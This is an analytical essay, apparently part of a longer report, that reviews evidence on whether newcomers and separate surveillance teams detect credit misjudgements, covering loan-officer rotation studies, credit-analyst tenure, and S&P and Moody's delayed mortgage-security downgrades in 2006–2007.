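Supporters of separate monitoring expect newcomers to recognise mistakes that the original assessors are reluctant to recognise themselves. Researchers have tested this mostly in banks and rating agencies, where staff change jobs often and later defaults show whose judgement was right. Most of them studied what happens when a new person takes over a case, or is about to, rather than a separate monitoring team, so their results bear on only part of the argument for separation.

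### Standing by a failing decision

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to stand by one's own earlier decision after bad news, often by putting in more money. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, described how people who have suffered a setback try to recover the loss by committing still more, and can become trapped in a cycle. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984), in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, summarised earlier research, which found that managers put more new money into an investment after bad news if they had made the first decision themselves than if a colleague had.

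Much of that research used students in laboratories, but in 1987 Staw and Ross advised companies to replace managers halfway through a project, or to have different people make the first and later decisions. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (1989), Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this advice on 123 employees of an international engineering firm who had managerial experience.

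Each employee imagined running a division that had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. The division had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Half the employees read that they had approved the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. Within each half, some read that whoever approved it had shown good judgement, and others read that the person had shown poor judgement. The employees could then stop, or spend the last $40,000 for a 20 per cent chance of recovering the whole $100,000. That chance is worth $20,000 on average, so continuing would lose money on average.

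| Who approved the spending | Verdict on the decision | Continued | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | Good judgement | 21 | 10 |
| The employee | Poor judgement | 9 | 20 |
| A predecessor | Good judgement | 11 | 17 |
| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 | 15 |

Thirty of the 60 employees who had supposedly approved the spending continued, as did 26 of the 58 who had taken over from a predecessor. The difference of about 5 percentage points is far too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Praise or criticism made much more difference, but only to those who felt responsible, of whom 68 per cent continued after praise and 31 per cent after criticism. Dunegan and colleagues concluded that a firm would do better to keep its original decision makers and tell them bluntly about disappointing results than to replace them.

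The experiment probably understates how attached people are to their own decisions, because the participants had not really approved anything and their careers were not at stake. The advice to keep the original people and criticise them is also harder to follow in a real firm. Participants were given the criticism, but in a firm somebody has to work out that the decision was poor and tell the person who made it. A monitoring team could do that, even if the original assessor kept the case.

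Newcomers can also become committed to a predecessor's decision. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, told 55 students about a man who had invested $5 million in one of a company's two divisions, which then did worse than the other. The students had to divide another $10 million between the two. Those who had first imagined the man's thoughts and feelings put a little over half a standard deviation more into his failing division than those who had tried to be objective. A second experiment, in which 54 students judged an employee someone else had hired, found an effect of about the same size. In a third, 33 economics students put more money into the failing division if they had just written about working with other people than if they had written about working alone.

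These experiments were small. They suggest that some newcomers are more detached than others, but they do not show that newcomers are no better than the original decision-makers, because none of them compared the two groups. Still, a surveillance analyst who shares an office, a training course and a boss with the original analysts may not be much of an outsider.

### New managers and old loans

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) studied this question in banks in *Escalation at the credit window*. A bank that expects to lose money on its loans sets aside a provision, which reduces its profit, and it writes a loan off when it gives up on it. Managers have some freedom over when to do either. If escalation of commitment is a problem in banks, we would expect senior managers to delay both for loans made while they were in charge, and their successors to act sooner.

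The data covered 132 Californian banks over nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted higher provisions and more write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which counts against the alternative explanation that banks were dismissing managers after bad results. A common cause, such as a change of owner or a weakening local economy, could still have led banks both to replace their managers and to recognise more losses.

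That worry is serious because bad loans often lead to staff changes. *Credit and Punishment* (2020) traced the careers of corporate bankers and found that they were more likely to leave after their borrowers were downgraded, defaulted or went bankrupt, especially if the losses were severe or the loan terms had been loose. A researcher who compared loans inherited from departed bankers with other loans would find that the newcomers had worse loans to report, even if they were no more honest than the bankers they replaced.

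The best way to avoid this problem is to study managers who left for a reason unconnected with their loans. In *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019) used the chief executives of India's government-owned banks, who have to retire at 60. For 79 such departures since 2002, they compared the bank with similar government-owned banks that kept their chief executive in the same quarter. Provisions measured against income rose by 8.5 per cent in the new chief executive's first quarter. There was no unusual change in the outgoing chief executive's last quarter.

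There are at least three explanations for this. The new chief executives may have been telling the truth about loans their predecessors had covered up. They may have loaded losses onto the first quarter to make later results look better, which accountants call taking a "big bath". Or they may have been protecting themselves against blame for loans they did not yet understand. Sarkar and colleagues rejected the big bath explanation because the extra provisions mainly reflected loans that later went bad. They also doubted the first explanation, for two reasons. Lending fell by about 7 per cent in the year of the change, but not because banks stopped "evergreening", which means lending a struggling borrower more money so that its old loan looks healthy. Bank shares also fell by 1.7 per cent around the announcement of the new chief executive's first results, whereas earlier studies had found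 that investors welcomed the truth. Sarkar and colleagues therefore favoured the third explanation.

The share price is a weak guide, since investors may sell simply because they have learned that the loans are worse than they thought. The chief executives' motives matter less for judging a monitoring system than whether they were right, and their extra provisions did match later bad loans. This is some of the better evidence that newcomers recognise failures sooner. However, a chief executive who cuts lending out of caution will probably turn away some sound borrowers too.

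One person could plausibly make this much difference. Bischof and Rudolf (2025), in *Manager characteristics and the informativeness of banks' loan loss provisioning*, found that individual managers account for about 19 per cent of banks' loan loss provisions. But provisions cover both failures that the original assessors missed and failures that developed later, and separating them would take the kind of loan-by-loan judgement that the OCC made in the leveraged-loan dispute. A chief executive also rarely approves individual loans. A retiring one may feel responsible for the bank's lending as a whole, but that is not quite the same as defending their own judgement.

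### Loans that officers keep to themselves

*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied decisions made further down the hierarchy, by commercial lenders. Monitoring the lenders more closely reduced escalation of commitment, and so did replacing them. But when the bank was likely to take these measures, some lenders responded by resisting a downgrade of the borrower and committing themselves further to that borrower. The paper calls this "intervention avoidance".

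Suppose a bank rates its loans from 1 to 9, with 9 the worst, and passes any loan rated 6 or worse to a specialist. A loan officer who thinks a borrower deserves a 6 can keep the loan by rating it 5. The specialist will then never see it, however good they are at spotting bad loans. Banks that require officers to hand over troubled loans after a predefined event can have the same problem if that event is the officer's own rating.

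Intervention avoidance also complicates the research. Loans tend to reach a new loan officer when the original officer was willing to report trouble, while loans whose trouble is being hidden stay with the original officer. If the new officers then seem more willing to face losses, part of the difference may come from the loans they received. A bank could reduce both problems by transferring loans on a trigger outside the original officer's control, such as a late payment, a fixed date or random selection.

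### The threat of a successor

A large multinational bank in Argentina did use a fixed date. Its policy recommended that no loan officer look after the same business for more than three years. Hertzberg and colleagues used this rule to study how the prospect of a handover changes what officers report. Their records covered 100 officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms from the end of 1997 to the end of 2004, although the main analysis stops in December 2001.

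The date mattered because most other reassignments at the bank were far from random. When a firm fell more than 30 days behind on its interest, the bank often moved it to a specialist in restructuring and foreclosure. But the three-year rule depended only on when the officer had started handling the firm. Once an officer had handled a firm for 34 months, the relationship had a 58 per cent chance of ending within three months.

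Officers at this bank both managed their borrowers and rated them every month. According to Hertzberg and colleagues, giving a borrower a bad rating therefore harms an officer's reputation for managing borrowers but helps their reputation for spotting trouble.

Their model can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose half of all officers are skilled. Skilled officers' borrowers stay healthy 70 per cent of the time, and unskilled officers' borrowers 30 per cent of the time. If a borrower is in trouble, a skilled officer notices 65 per cent of the time and an unskilled one 35 per cent. A bank that receives a report of trouble can then work out the chance that the officer is skilled:

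(0.30 × 0.65) / (0.30 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.35) = 0.44

The bank's opinion of the officer started at 50 per cent, so the officer loses a little by reporting the trouble. If officers routinely stay silent and nobody else will look at the borrower, silence leaves it at 50 per cent, and the officer is better off hiding the trouble. Now suppose a successor will have an even chance of noticing the trouble, and the bank expects officers to report what they know.

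| What the officer does | What happens next | Chance that the officer is skilled, in the bank's view |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the trouble | – | 44% |
| Stays silent | The successor finds it | 19% |
| Stays silent | The successor does not find it | 59% |

Silence now averages 39 per cent, worse than 44 per cent for reporting. Exposure is so damaging because the bank concludes that the officer both managed the borrower badly and failed to notice.

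The bank rated firms from 1, the safest, to 5. Hertzberg and colleagues tested how informative these ratings were by comparing the default rates of firms rated 1 and 2, after allowing for the ratings that other banks gave the same firms at the same time. At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, those rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than those rated 1. By the end of the second year, the difference had disappeared, so the officers' choice between the two ratings no longer helped predict default. At the end of the third year, when a handover was near, the difference was 28 percentage points.

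Officers who eventually kept their borrowers showed the same pattern, so the threat of a handover was enough to produce it. The pattern did not appear in ratings that a computer calculated from accounts and payment records. This suggests that the officers were still gathering information in the second year, and they probably knew about the problems but did not report them. The optimism was also greater where the officer had increased the firm's borrowing the most, as one would expect if people protect their own lending decisions.

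The officers had good reason to fear exposure. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15 per cent fewer firms. If a successor exposed the problem instead, the reduction was at least twice as large. Successors who downgraded a firm within their first six months suffered no penalty. Unlike their younger colleagues, the oldest quarter of officers, those over 38, did not change their ratings as a handover approached. Presumably one bad loan would not damage their reputations, so the threat of exposure may be weaker for senior staff in general.

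This is strong evidence that the prospect of a second reviewer brings failures to light, but the second reviewer did not find most of them. Downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before the handover period as in the six months after it. The old and new officers' ratings around the handover also predicted default equally well. The new officers did not recognise failures that the original officers had been unable to see, but their expected arrival led the original officers to report failures they already knew about.

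Failures did not come out promptly either. An officer who noticed trouble in month 15 had reason to keep quiet about it for more than a year, hoping the firm would recover before the handover approached. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could move officers at random, which would maintain the threat of a handover throughout and require fewer moves. A monitoring team could achieve much the same effect without moving anybody by reviewing a random selection of loans each month.

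### When the successor cannot check

The threat works only if the successor can find out what the officer has hidden, which is hard when the borrowers are small farmers who keep few records. Bhowal and colleagues studied 45,592 crop loans that 51 officers of a state-owned Indian bank made to such farmers between October 2005 and May 2011. This bank also moved its officers after about three years, and its unions resisted exceptions, so transfers had little to do with how well an officer's loans were doing.

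Each loan lasted a year, so an officer who had served two and a half years could expect somebody else to collect any new loan. An officer who left earlier because of an administrative need would usually not have expected this when making the last few loans. Bhowal and colleagues compared each officer's loans from the final six months with the same officer's earlier ones. The final loans defaulted less often than the earlier ones among officers who left early, but more often among officers who had expected to leave. A newcomer had to collect the final loans in both groups, so the newcomer's inexperience cannot explain the difference.

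The 2014 draft of what became *Costs of Job Rotation* puts the resulting rise in defaults at 7.5 per cent in its summary and 10.7 per cent in its main text. Borrowers' credit histories with the bank, which anyone could check, were no worse than usual for the final loans. The officers seem to have cut back on work that a successor could not verify. The published version concludes that the balance between fear of discovery and shared blame depends on how much of the relevant information can be written down.

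That explanation reconciles the Argentine and Indian results fairly well. The Argentine borrowers were businesses with accounts, and most of them also borrowed from other banks that rated them. But Hertzberg and colleagues measured how honestly officers reported on existing loans, while Bhowal and colleagues measured the quality of new loans made shortly before a handover. The Indian study does not show that new officers were slow to recognise bad loans. If anything, they were wary, since borrowers who had got their last loan from the previous officer were less likely to get another from the new one. This does not establish whether the new officers turned away the right farmers.

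A handover can also cause the failures that a newcomer then reports. In *Does Soft Information Matters?*, Drexler and Schoar (2011) studied BancoEstado, a Chilean bank that lends to very small businesses. When a loan officer went on long, unexpected sick leave, clients became 1.7 percentage points more likely to miss a payment, an increase of about 16 per cent, and less likely to take out a new loan from the bank. Because the illness was unrelated to the state of the loans, the handover probably caused many of these missed payments, although a replacement may also have revealed a few problems that the absent officer had been hiding.

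The effect differed for other kinds of absence. When an officer went on maternity leave, missed payments did not rise. Drexler and Schoar point out that the bank and the officer had months to prepare clients for the change. When the bank had fired the officer, missed payments and interest rates rose steeply. This fits a newcomer cleaning up bad loans, but it also fits the bank having fired the officer because of those loans. The published version, *Do Relationships Matter?* (2014), concludes that the cost of losing an employee depends partly on that person's incentive to pass on what they know.

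Recent, larger-scale evidence from Brazil supports this. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that high staff turnover made banks riskier and less successful, particularly when loan officers left or when turnover reduced the staff's experience. An earlier version, *Labor turnover and bank risk* (2022), used monthly employment records from 2003 to 2019 and attributed this to lost institutional memory, as banks replaced senior officers with junior ones. A planned handover between two experienced officers should do less harm.

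### New analysts at rating agencies

Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison, because analysts at different agencies often rate the same firm at the same time. In *Do Credit Analysts Matter?*, Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2014) matched 44,829 rating announcements on 1,721 US firms, made by Fitch, Moody's and S&P between 2000 and 2011, to the analysts responsible. They compared ratings of the same firm in the same quarter to set aside differences between firms. When the agencies disagreed about a firm, the identity of the analysts explained 27 to 30 per cent of the variation.

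Credit analysts rated a firm more generously the longer they covered it. Each additional year raised their rating by about a tenth of a notch relative to other agencies' ratings, where a notch is one step, such as from BBB to BBB+. After five years this adds up to about half a notch, compared with an average gap of only about 1.3 notches when agencies disagreed.

Fracassi and colleagues then checked whether the analysts' generosity was justified. Investors demand a higher interest rate from a riskier firm, and the extra interest that they demand over a safe bond is called the credit spread. If an analyst rates a firm more highly than the other agencies do, and its spread narrows over the next three years, events have borne the analyst out. The accuracy score is:

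accuracy = −(notches above the other agencies) × (change in the credit spread)

When a spread widens by half a percentage point, an analyst whose earlier rating was one notch more generous than the others' scores −0.5, and one whose rating was one notch harsher scores +0.5. On this measure, accuracy fell as an analyst's years with a firm increased. After 3.3 years, the decline was about as large as the advantage of analysts with an MBA over those without one.

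Analysts who had worked longer at their agency were more accurate, so the trouble seems to come from familiarity with a particular firm rather than from experience in general. Analysts may have grown close to the firm's managers or overestimated how well they knew it. Once Fracassi and colleagues accounted for the individual analysts, the number of years that an agency had covered a firm made little difference, apart from a small fall in accuracy. Mählmann's result that firms with a long relationship with S&P got higher ratings than they deserved may therefore reflect the analysts' familiarity with those firms more than the agency's. This makes the result more useful to supporters of rotation, because an agency can change its analysts more easily than its clients.

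Fracassi and colleagues suggest that regulators might require agencies to rotate their analysts. Their results support rotation more strongly than a one-off split between first assessors and a monitoring team. Analysts' optimism built up gradually, so a surveillance analyst who covers the same firm for a decade would presumably develop it too.

In *A Closer Look at Credit Rating Processes*, Dinkelaker, Mattig and Morkoetter (2019) examined what happens when a new analyst takes over, using long-term ratings of S&P 500 companies between 2002 and 2015. After an agency appointed a new analyst, it changed its ratings more often, and the ratings tended to get worse. Dinkelaker and colleagues also took this as support for compulsory analyst rotation.

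But a new analyst can downgrade more firms without being better at finding the overrated ones. Suppose ten of 100 firms have ratings that are too high, and two new analysts each downgrade 12 firms. One downgrades eight of the overrated firms and wrongly downgrades four others. The other has no insight into which firms are overrated and catches one, about as many as chance would produce. The first has a conditional catch rate of 80 per cent and the second 10 per cent, but both would produce the same rise in downgrades. Telling them apart requires knowing what happened to the firms later, which is why the measure of accuracy in Fracassi and colleagues' study is valuable.

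A burst of activity after a handover could also occur because new analysts have to study a firm from the beginning, whereas their predecessors may only have been checking each quarter's results against expectations. If the full review, rather than the change of analyst, reveals the problems, an agency could get much of the benefit by asking its existing analysts to rate the firm from scratch every few years. New analysts may also have their own reasons for downgrading, including their prospects of promotion.

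### A new person in the same job

These studies are better evidence about replacing people than about having a second team monitor them. A new officer in Argentina visited the firm, talked to its managers and recommended how much to lend, whereas a loan reviewer may see only the file and would probably find less. Officers may therefore worry less about a loan review than about a successor, unless the reviewers can also talk to borrowers.

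In other ways a separate team should do better than a replacement officer. New officers soon become responsible for the loans they take over, and in Argentina ratings became less informative again after the handover period. A reviewer who never lends money has less to defend. Because loan review leaves the original officer in place, the losses in Chile and Brazil are a poor guide to the losses it would cause.

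Unlike some monitoring teams, the newcomers in these studies also had the authority to act on what they found. The new chief executives in India could raise provisions in their first quarter, and the new loan officers in Argentina could change a rating within the month.

Most of the newcomers had much the same information and methods as the people they replaced. The studies are therefore a reasonable test of whether new people help, but they can't show what a team gains from better data or from retesting old cases with a new method. In Argentina, the original officers and their successors rated firms equally well when both were honest. If that is also true elsewhere, new people alone may add little beyond more honest ratings.

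To test this directly, researchers could leave every loan with its original officer and also send a random half of the loans to a separate review team. Some bank examinations already choose loans at random. The researchers could count the faults that existed at the start, record who found each one and when, and track how many of the loans that the reviewers cleared later failed. They would also need a third group of loans whose officers did not know that a review was possible, because officers who knew might report faults before the review began.

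## The surveillance of mortgage securities before and during the 2007 downgrades

Moody's and S&P both had separate surveillance groups when the US housing market began to decline in 2006, so their record is a more direct test of a second team than studies of new loan officers. It is also unusually well documented, because the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected the agencies' internal emails and quoted many of them in its 2011 report on the financial crisis. However, the senators investigated this case because it had ended badly, so it is not typical, and their staff chose which emails to quote.

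The bonds were residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), which are backed by pools of home loans, and collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are backed by pools of other bonds, often RMBS. Both are divided into slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the AAA tranches last. Many of the home loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers had weak credit records.

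### Who reported to whom

The agencies' contracts obliged them to monitor each rating for the life of the bond, and they charged issuers an annual fee for this. At S&P, Susan Barnes led the group that rated new RMBS from 2005. Ernestine Warner led RMBS surveillance from 2001 to 2008 and reported to D'Erchia.

Joanne Rose, the head of structured finance ratings, reviewed D'Erchia's performance. S&P's former president, Kathleen Corbet, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the person in Rose's post ran the group that issued the mortgage ratings. So the surveillance staff were independent of the analysts who had rated the bonds, but not of the executive responsible for those analysts' work. By the definition used here, they were only partly separate, which mattered once D'Erchia and Rose disagreed.

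### Better models, for new bonds only

Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until he retired in 2005, traced the trouble to early 2004. His analysts had collected data on about 2.8 million loans, while the model then in use was based on about 650,000. The larger set suggested that the model underestimated the risk of some subprime loans and some "Alt-A" loans, which came with little or no documentation. S&P adjusted the model in March 2005 but, as far as Raiter knew, never introduced the version based on the full data. He thought it should have been obvious by then that some bonds rated in 2004 had too little protection.

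In July 2006 S&P made a much larger change, adopting a model under which it required 40 per cent more protection against losses on investment-grade subprime RMBS (those rated BBB– or better). In an example with invented figures, a BBB bond rated that spring has $50 million of lower-ranking claims beneath it to absorb losses. S&P would have required $70 million for an identical bond in August. The spring bond would therefore have been $20 million short of S&P's new standard, even if every borrower in the pool was still paying on time.

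The comparable figure for Moody's is about 30 per cent, but is harder to interpret. Moody's raised its requirements gradually between 2003 and 2006, partly, it said, because the loans had become riskier. A 2003 bond backed by safer loans may therefore have had enough protection. The subcommittee answered that many older pools held the same kinds of loan that the agencies had recalibrated their models to assess. This is probably true of bonds from 2005 and early 2006, and less so of earlier ones.

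Neither agency ran its old RMBS through the new model in 2006 or the first half of 2007. S&P announced in June 2006 that it would make no wholesale rating changes in July unless a particular deal's performance had deteriorated. When Senator Carl Levin asked Barnes whether the new model would have produced downgrades, she told the subcommittee that it would "possibly" have given different ratings at the time of issue.

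The agencies' stated reason was the one D'Erchia gave Levin, that they had actual payment figures to go by. In an internal email in October 2005, Roy Chun, a surveillance manager who reported to D'Erchia, listed other reasons why S&P had not usually re-rated old deals when its methods changed. S&P lacked the staff and worried about disrupting the market. Surveillance also did not have the same models and information as the group rating new deals, and for some assets it had no cash flow model at all. Several S&P managers and analysts told the subcommittee that staffing and market disruption were the real reasons. D'Erchia denied under oath that resources were a factor.

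Raiter testified that the surveillance manager had refused to use the ratings model, which suggests that a lack of tools was not the team's only problem. He also said that upper management resisted re-rating because it feared more volatile ratings and lost revenue. He listed the separation of surveillance from the initial rating as one cause of the agencies' failure. D'Erchia valued having two methods, but in 2006 this meant that the people who knew the old standard was too lenient were rating new bonds, while the people responsible for the old bonds were using a different method.

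S&P had the same argument over CDOs. It had a revised CDO model ready in the summer of 2005 but took more than a year to introduce it, largely because it could not decide how to treat existing deals. The head of the CDO group wrote that S&P did not have the capacity to run them all through the new model, and that some colleagues doubted whether doing so would be responsible towards the market. A draft policy from May 2006 proposed running most of them in batches and looking closely at any that came out more than three notches from their current rating. But a deal that failed only because the new model was stricter would have gone to a special committee instead of the normal surveillance process. The subcommittee could not establish whether S&P ever carried out the screening.

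The policy also gave banks a reason to get deals rated before the models changed. One CDO trader's theory was that RMBS from June 2006 had a poor reputation because banks had "crammed" them with bad loans to beat S&P's July revision. If the theory was right, the bonds that most needed retesting were those rated just before the new model took effect. Moody's also used its old method for some deals it had not yet rated. In May 2007, Morgan Stanley thanked a Moody's manager for agreeing to this for a list of transactions already under way. Arturo Cifuentes, a former Moody's analyst, told the senators that an agency that changes its model without retesting existing bonds creates two classes of bond with the same rating.

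### Rules that delayed a downgrade

Surveillance at S&P also faced limits on when and how far it could lower ratings. A senior executive described these limits to Warner in a July 2007 email, just before the mass downgrades. Surveillance could lower a rating only after the bond had suffered realised losses, and preferably by no more than three notches at a time. It should leave the higher tranches alone if they still passed S&P's stressed cash-flow tests. The executive objected to these limits and wrote that ratings should depend on expected performance, not just the monthly record.

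A bad mortgage produces a realised loss only after the borrower has missed several payments and the lender has foreclosed and sold the house for less than the debt. A team that has to wait for realised losses will always be among the last to act, however closely it follows missed payments. D'Erchia testified that delinquencies from late 2006 to mid-2007 were unlike anything S&P had seen before, but that the deals under review had reported no significant realised losses.

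The three-notch preference slowed downgrades further. A bond has to fall ten notches to go from AAA to BB+, the highest "junk" rating, which takes four downgrades at three notches a time. When the agencies finally acted, they abandoned this pace. *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone, and 500 tranches that fell by more than ten notches.

D'Erchia said that S&P began putting bonds on CreditWatch without waiting for losses in February 2007. The July email seems to contradict him, since it describes surveillance as limited "up to this point". Both accounts could be true if the February change applied to warnings but not to downgrades. Tillman (2007), testifying for S&P before the Senate Banking Committee, explained that S&P uses CreditWatch to tell the market that a rating may change after a pending review. The bond and the CDOs that hold it keep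 their ratings in the meantime.

### Too many bonds to watch

In 2007 about 26 analysts at Moody's monitored more than 13,000 CDO securities, or about 500 each. To review each security once a year, an analyst would have had to finish about two every working day. The true load was lighter, because one CDO issues several securities and an analyst can study them together. Still, the number was embarrassing enough that a reader of a draft article on Moody's CDO surveillance suggested leaving it out, in case critics made the comparison.

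For S&P, Warner's emails to colleagues give a running account:

| Date | What Warner reported |
|---|---|
| Spring 2006 | A record 5,900 RMBS deals to monitor, and growing anxiety |
| June 2006 | A project covering 863 deals, plus a backlog of deals with out-of-date ratings |
| December 2006 | Nearly 1,000 deals whose performance data were more than a month old |
| February 2007 | Too few staff for the existing work, let alone earlier downgrades |

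If the number of deals had not changed much since the spring, roughly one in six had stale data by December. This was a serious weakness, because the team's whole defence was that it could see what was happening. In an internal review in January 2006, S&P had already called its monitoring of the less active US RMBS issuers "substantially below par".

Surveillance staff also helped to rate new bonds. Barnes told the subcommittee that almost half of the RMBS surveillance staff did so while she led that group, and that each might have spent up to a quarter of their time on it. Surveillance therefore lost at most about an eighth of its capacity this way. That is not enough to explain the backlog, but it shows that rating new bonds took priority over surveillance in years when the three largest agencies' combined revenue roughly doubled.

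In April 2007 a managing director and Warner worked out that the group was seven people short. It may have had enough staff to cover the bonds issued before 2006, though they lacked seniority and experience. Nobody was available to monitor the 2006 bonds in detail, which were the ones going bad.

Handovers to surveillance also caused trouble. In August 2007 someone at S&P wrote to complain about an unresolved matter on a CDO called Kodiak. Colleagues had said that the deal had already taken effect and so was surveillance's responsibility, the person wrote, "and I never heard about it again." The published summary does not show whether anyone in surveillance took up the matter. S&P later downgraded the deal.

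### Warnings from inside surveillance

Warner and D'Erchia recognised the problem well before S&P acted on it. In September 2006, ten months before the mass downgrades, an S&P employee wrote that the head of surveillance had described losses, loan by loan, in the high 40s to low 50s per cent. The employee wanted to publish the data but thought it might be "too much of a powder keg".

D'Erchia told the subcommittee that he raised the matter with senior management in late 2006. He wanted more resources and many more downgrades of subprime bonds. Rose disagreed about the downgrades, and the dispute continued into 2007. At the hearing he described her position more sympathetically. She had wanted surveillance to work with the new-ratings and research groups to find out whether borrowers who were going to default were simply doing so earlier than usual. If so, total losses over the life of the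 bonds might be no worse than expected. This was a reasonable question in late 2006 but less so by the following summer.

In February 2007 the head of S&P's criteria group told Warner he did not think the RMBS ratings would hold through the year, and asked her to start discussing earlier action on the worst deals. She wrote that her group could not cope with a new process on top of its existing work. D'Erchia offered her four or five new graduates, but she pointed out that they would not start until August. He later testified that he had moved staff over from other areas in the meantime and that this had solved the problem, but the April staffing model suggests otherwise.

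There is less evidence of this kind from Moody's. An April 2007 email, sent about three months before the agency announced its first mass downgrades, proposed a shared folder for information on subprime RMBS that staff had identified as potential "near future downgrades".

D'Erchia received a disappointing evaluation for 2007. He replied in writing that it had more to do with his differences with Rose over subprime than with his performance. In 2010, when he was again a managing director at S&P, he testified that he was unsure whether the cause was that dispute or personal issues. S&P had removed him from surveillance, where he oversaw more than 314 people, in a 2008 staff reduction. It then rehired him for a job in public finance with nobody to supervise. Warner lost her managerial post and moved to investor relations.

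These facts do not establish that S&P punished them for being right. The market for new mortgage bonds had collapsed by then, and a company that has had to downgrade thousands of ratings may well want new people in charge of surveillance. But colleagues could see that the two people who had pressed for action ended up with smaller jobs, and anyone who noticed the next problem might reasonably have kept quiet about it.

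### July 2007 and after

On 10 July 2007 S&P put 612 subprime RMBS on negative CreditWatch, and Moody's announced mass downgrades within days. That month S&P downgraded more than 1,000 RMBS and 100 CDO securities. On 30 January 2008 it downgraded or put on watch more than 8,200 securities. The subcommittee asked both agencies for records made at the time that showed how they had chosen which ratings to cut, but neither produced anything meaningful.

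A CDO's rating depends on the ratings of the bonds inside it, so each month of delay in downgrading RMBS allowed more CDOs to be misrated. Eric Kolchinsky managed the Moody's business that rated CDOs backed by subprime bonds. He testified to the subcommittee that in September 2007 he learned of severe downgrades coming for the 2006 subprime bonds, but that the understaffed RMBS group needed time to work out the new ratings. Banks were meanwhile pressing him to finish rating CDOs that contained those bonds. He believed that rating them on figures he knew to be wrong would be securities fraud. His manager declined to act, so he went to someone more senior, and on 21 September Moody's announced a procedure for marking down subprime bonds inside new CDOs. In October it downgraded more than $33 billion of subprime bonds, which led to the downgrade of over $570 billion of CDOs by the end of 2008.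 Moody's moved Kolchinsky to a smaller job with lower pay within two months of his speaking up.

Kolchinsky was an original assessor, not a member of the surveillance team. He acted quickly because he had a deadline and was personally responsible for the next rating. A surveillance analyst monitoring 500 securities had less deadline pressure and less personal responsibility.

The suddenness of the downgrades also did damage. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the senators' staff concluded the mass downgrades were, perhaps more than any other single event, the immediate trigger of the financial crisis. Pension funds and others who could hold only investment-grade bonds had to sell, and there were few buyers. The word "trigger" is about right, because the loans would have gone bad whatever the agencies did. The subcommittee thought that earlier and more gradual downgrades would have deflated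 the bubble slowly. That is plausible, though a wave of downgrades in the autumn of 2006 might have started the panic earlier.

By February 2010, 93 per cent of the AAA subprime RMBS tranches issued in 2006 had been downgraded to junk. Surveillance eventually caught nearly all of them, but at the end of June 2007 the agencies had not yet acted on most.

### The agencies' reply

Both agencies told the subcommittee that a pool's payment record predicts its losses better than a statistical model does. That is surely right for a seasoned pool in a stable market. But many of the loans were less than a year old and had little payment record. Many also had low starting rates, and their borrowers were counting on rising house prices to refinance before the rate went up. Such a borrower can pay on time for two years and still be unable to afford the loan at the higher rate.

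D'Erchia also argued, again correctly, that delinquencies had not always led to losses in the past. Borrowers in trouble could usually sell the house for more than they owed. By late 2006 house prices had peaked and such sales were becoming harder, so the pattern from the boom was a poor reason to wait.

Moody's dated the deterioration later than S&P did. Its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, said that the early performance of the 2006 loans resembled that of subprime loans in the recession of 2000 and 2001, and that the data did not look clearly worse until the second quarter of 2007. At S&P, D'Erchia dated the unprecedented delinquencies to late 2006. The two agencies were watching much the same market, so either the warning signs were more ambiguous than they look in hindsight or Moody's was slower to see them.

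D'Erchia testified that his RMBS group grew by 75 per cent from the start of 2003 through 2006, faster than the number of deals it monitored, and by another 57 per cent in 2007, to about two and three-quarter times its original size. This is hard to reconcile with Warner's emails unless the work per deal was also rising. It probably was, because a failing bond needs an analyst and a committee, while a healthy one needs only a brief check each month. Warner told the subcommittee that her resources had been adequate, which contradicts what she wrote at the time.

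The agencies had a better defence but made little use of it. Retesting with the 2006 models would have missed much of the problem. S&P rated its 2007 bonds under the tougher standard, and Moody's had raised its requirements too, yet 91 per cent of the AAA subprime tranches from 2007 were junk by early 2010, compared with 93 per cent of those from 2006. The comparison is rough because the 2007 loans may have been worse, as lenders made many of them near the top of the market. But the new models evidently still underestimated how far house prices could fall. Retesting in 2006 would have lowered some ratings and, more usefully, shown investors that the agencies no longer believed in their earlier standard, but it would probably have left most AAA ratings in place.

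The shortfall that S&P's model revealed in July 2006 existed when S&P rated the bonds, so it clearly counts as a failure that the original analysts missed. How much of the later collapse also counts depends on whether a careful analyst in 2005 should have allowed for a nationwide fall in house prices. Both agencies had been publishing warnings about the housing market for years, so it is difficult to argue that the risk was unimaginable.

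### Where the year went

The four steps of detection lag can be dated fairly well for an S&P bond from the first half of 2006.

| Step | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The fault exists | By June 2006 | S&P rates the bond under the old model |
| A signal exists | July 2006 | The new model calls for 40 per cent more protection |
| Someone notices | September 2006 at the latest | Warner tells a colleague about very heavy losses |
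| Someone acts | July 2007 | S&P begins the mass downgrades |

About two months passed between the signal and the first clear evidence that surveillance had noticed trouble, and about ten more before S&P acted on a large scale. Most of the avoidable delay therefore came after surveillance had noticed the trouble. The rule about realised losses, the disagreement with Rose and the fear of disrupting the market all contributed to that delay, and more observant analysts would not have removed any of them.

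The staff shortage complicates this a little. Even if S&P knew that subprime bonds in general were failing, it needed people and current data to work out which of 5,900 deals to downgrade and by how much. So the third step was also slow for individual bonds. Still, if S&P had wanted the answer, it could have hired more people in the autumn of 2006, when Warner was already asking for them.

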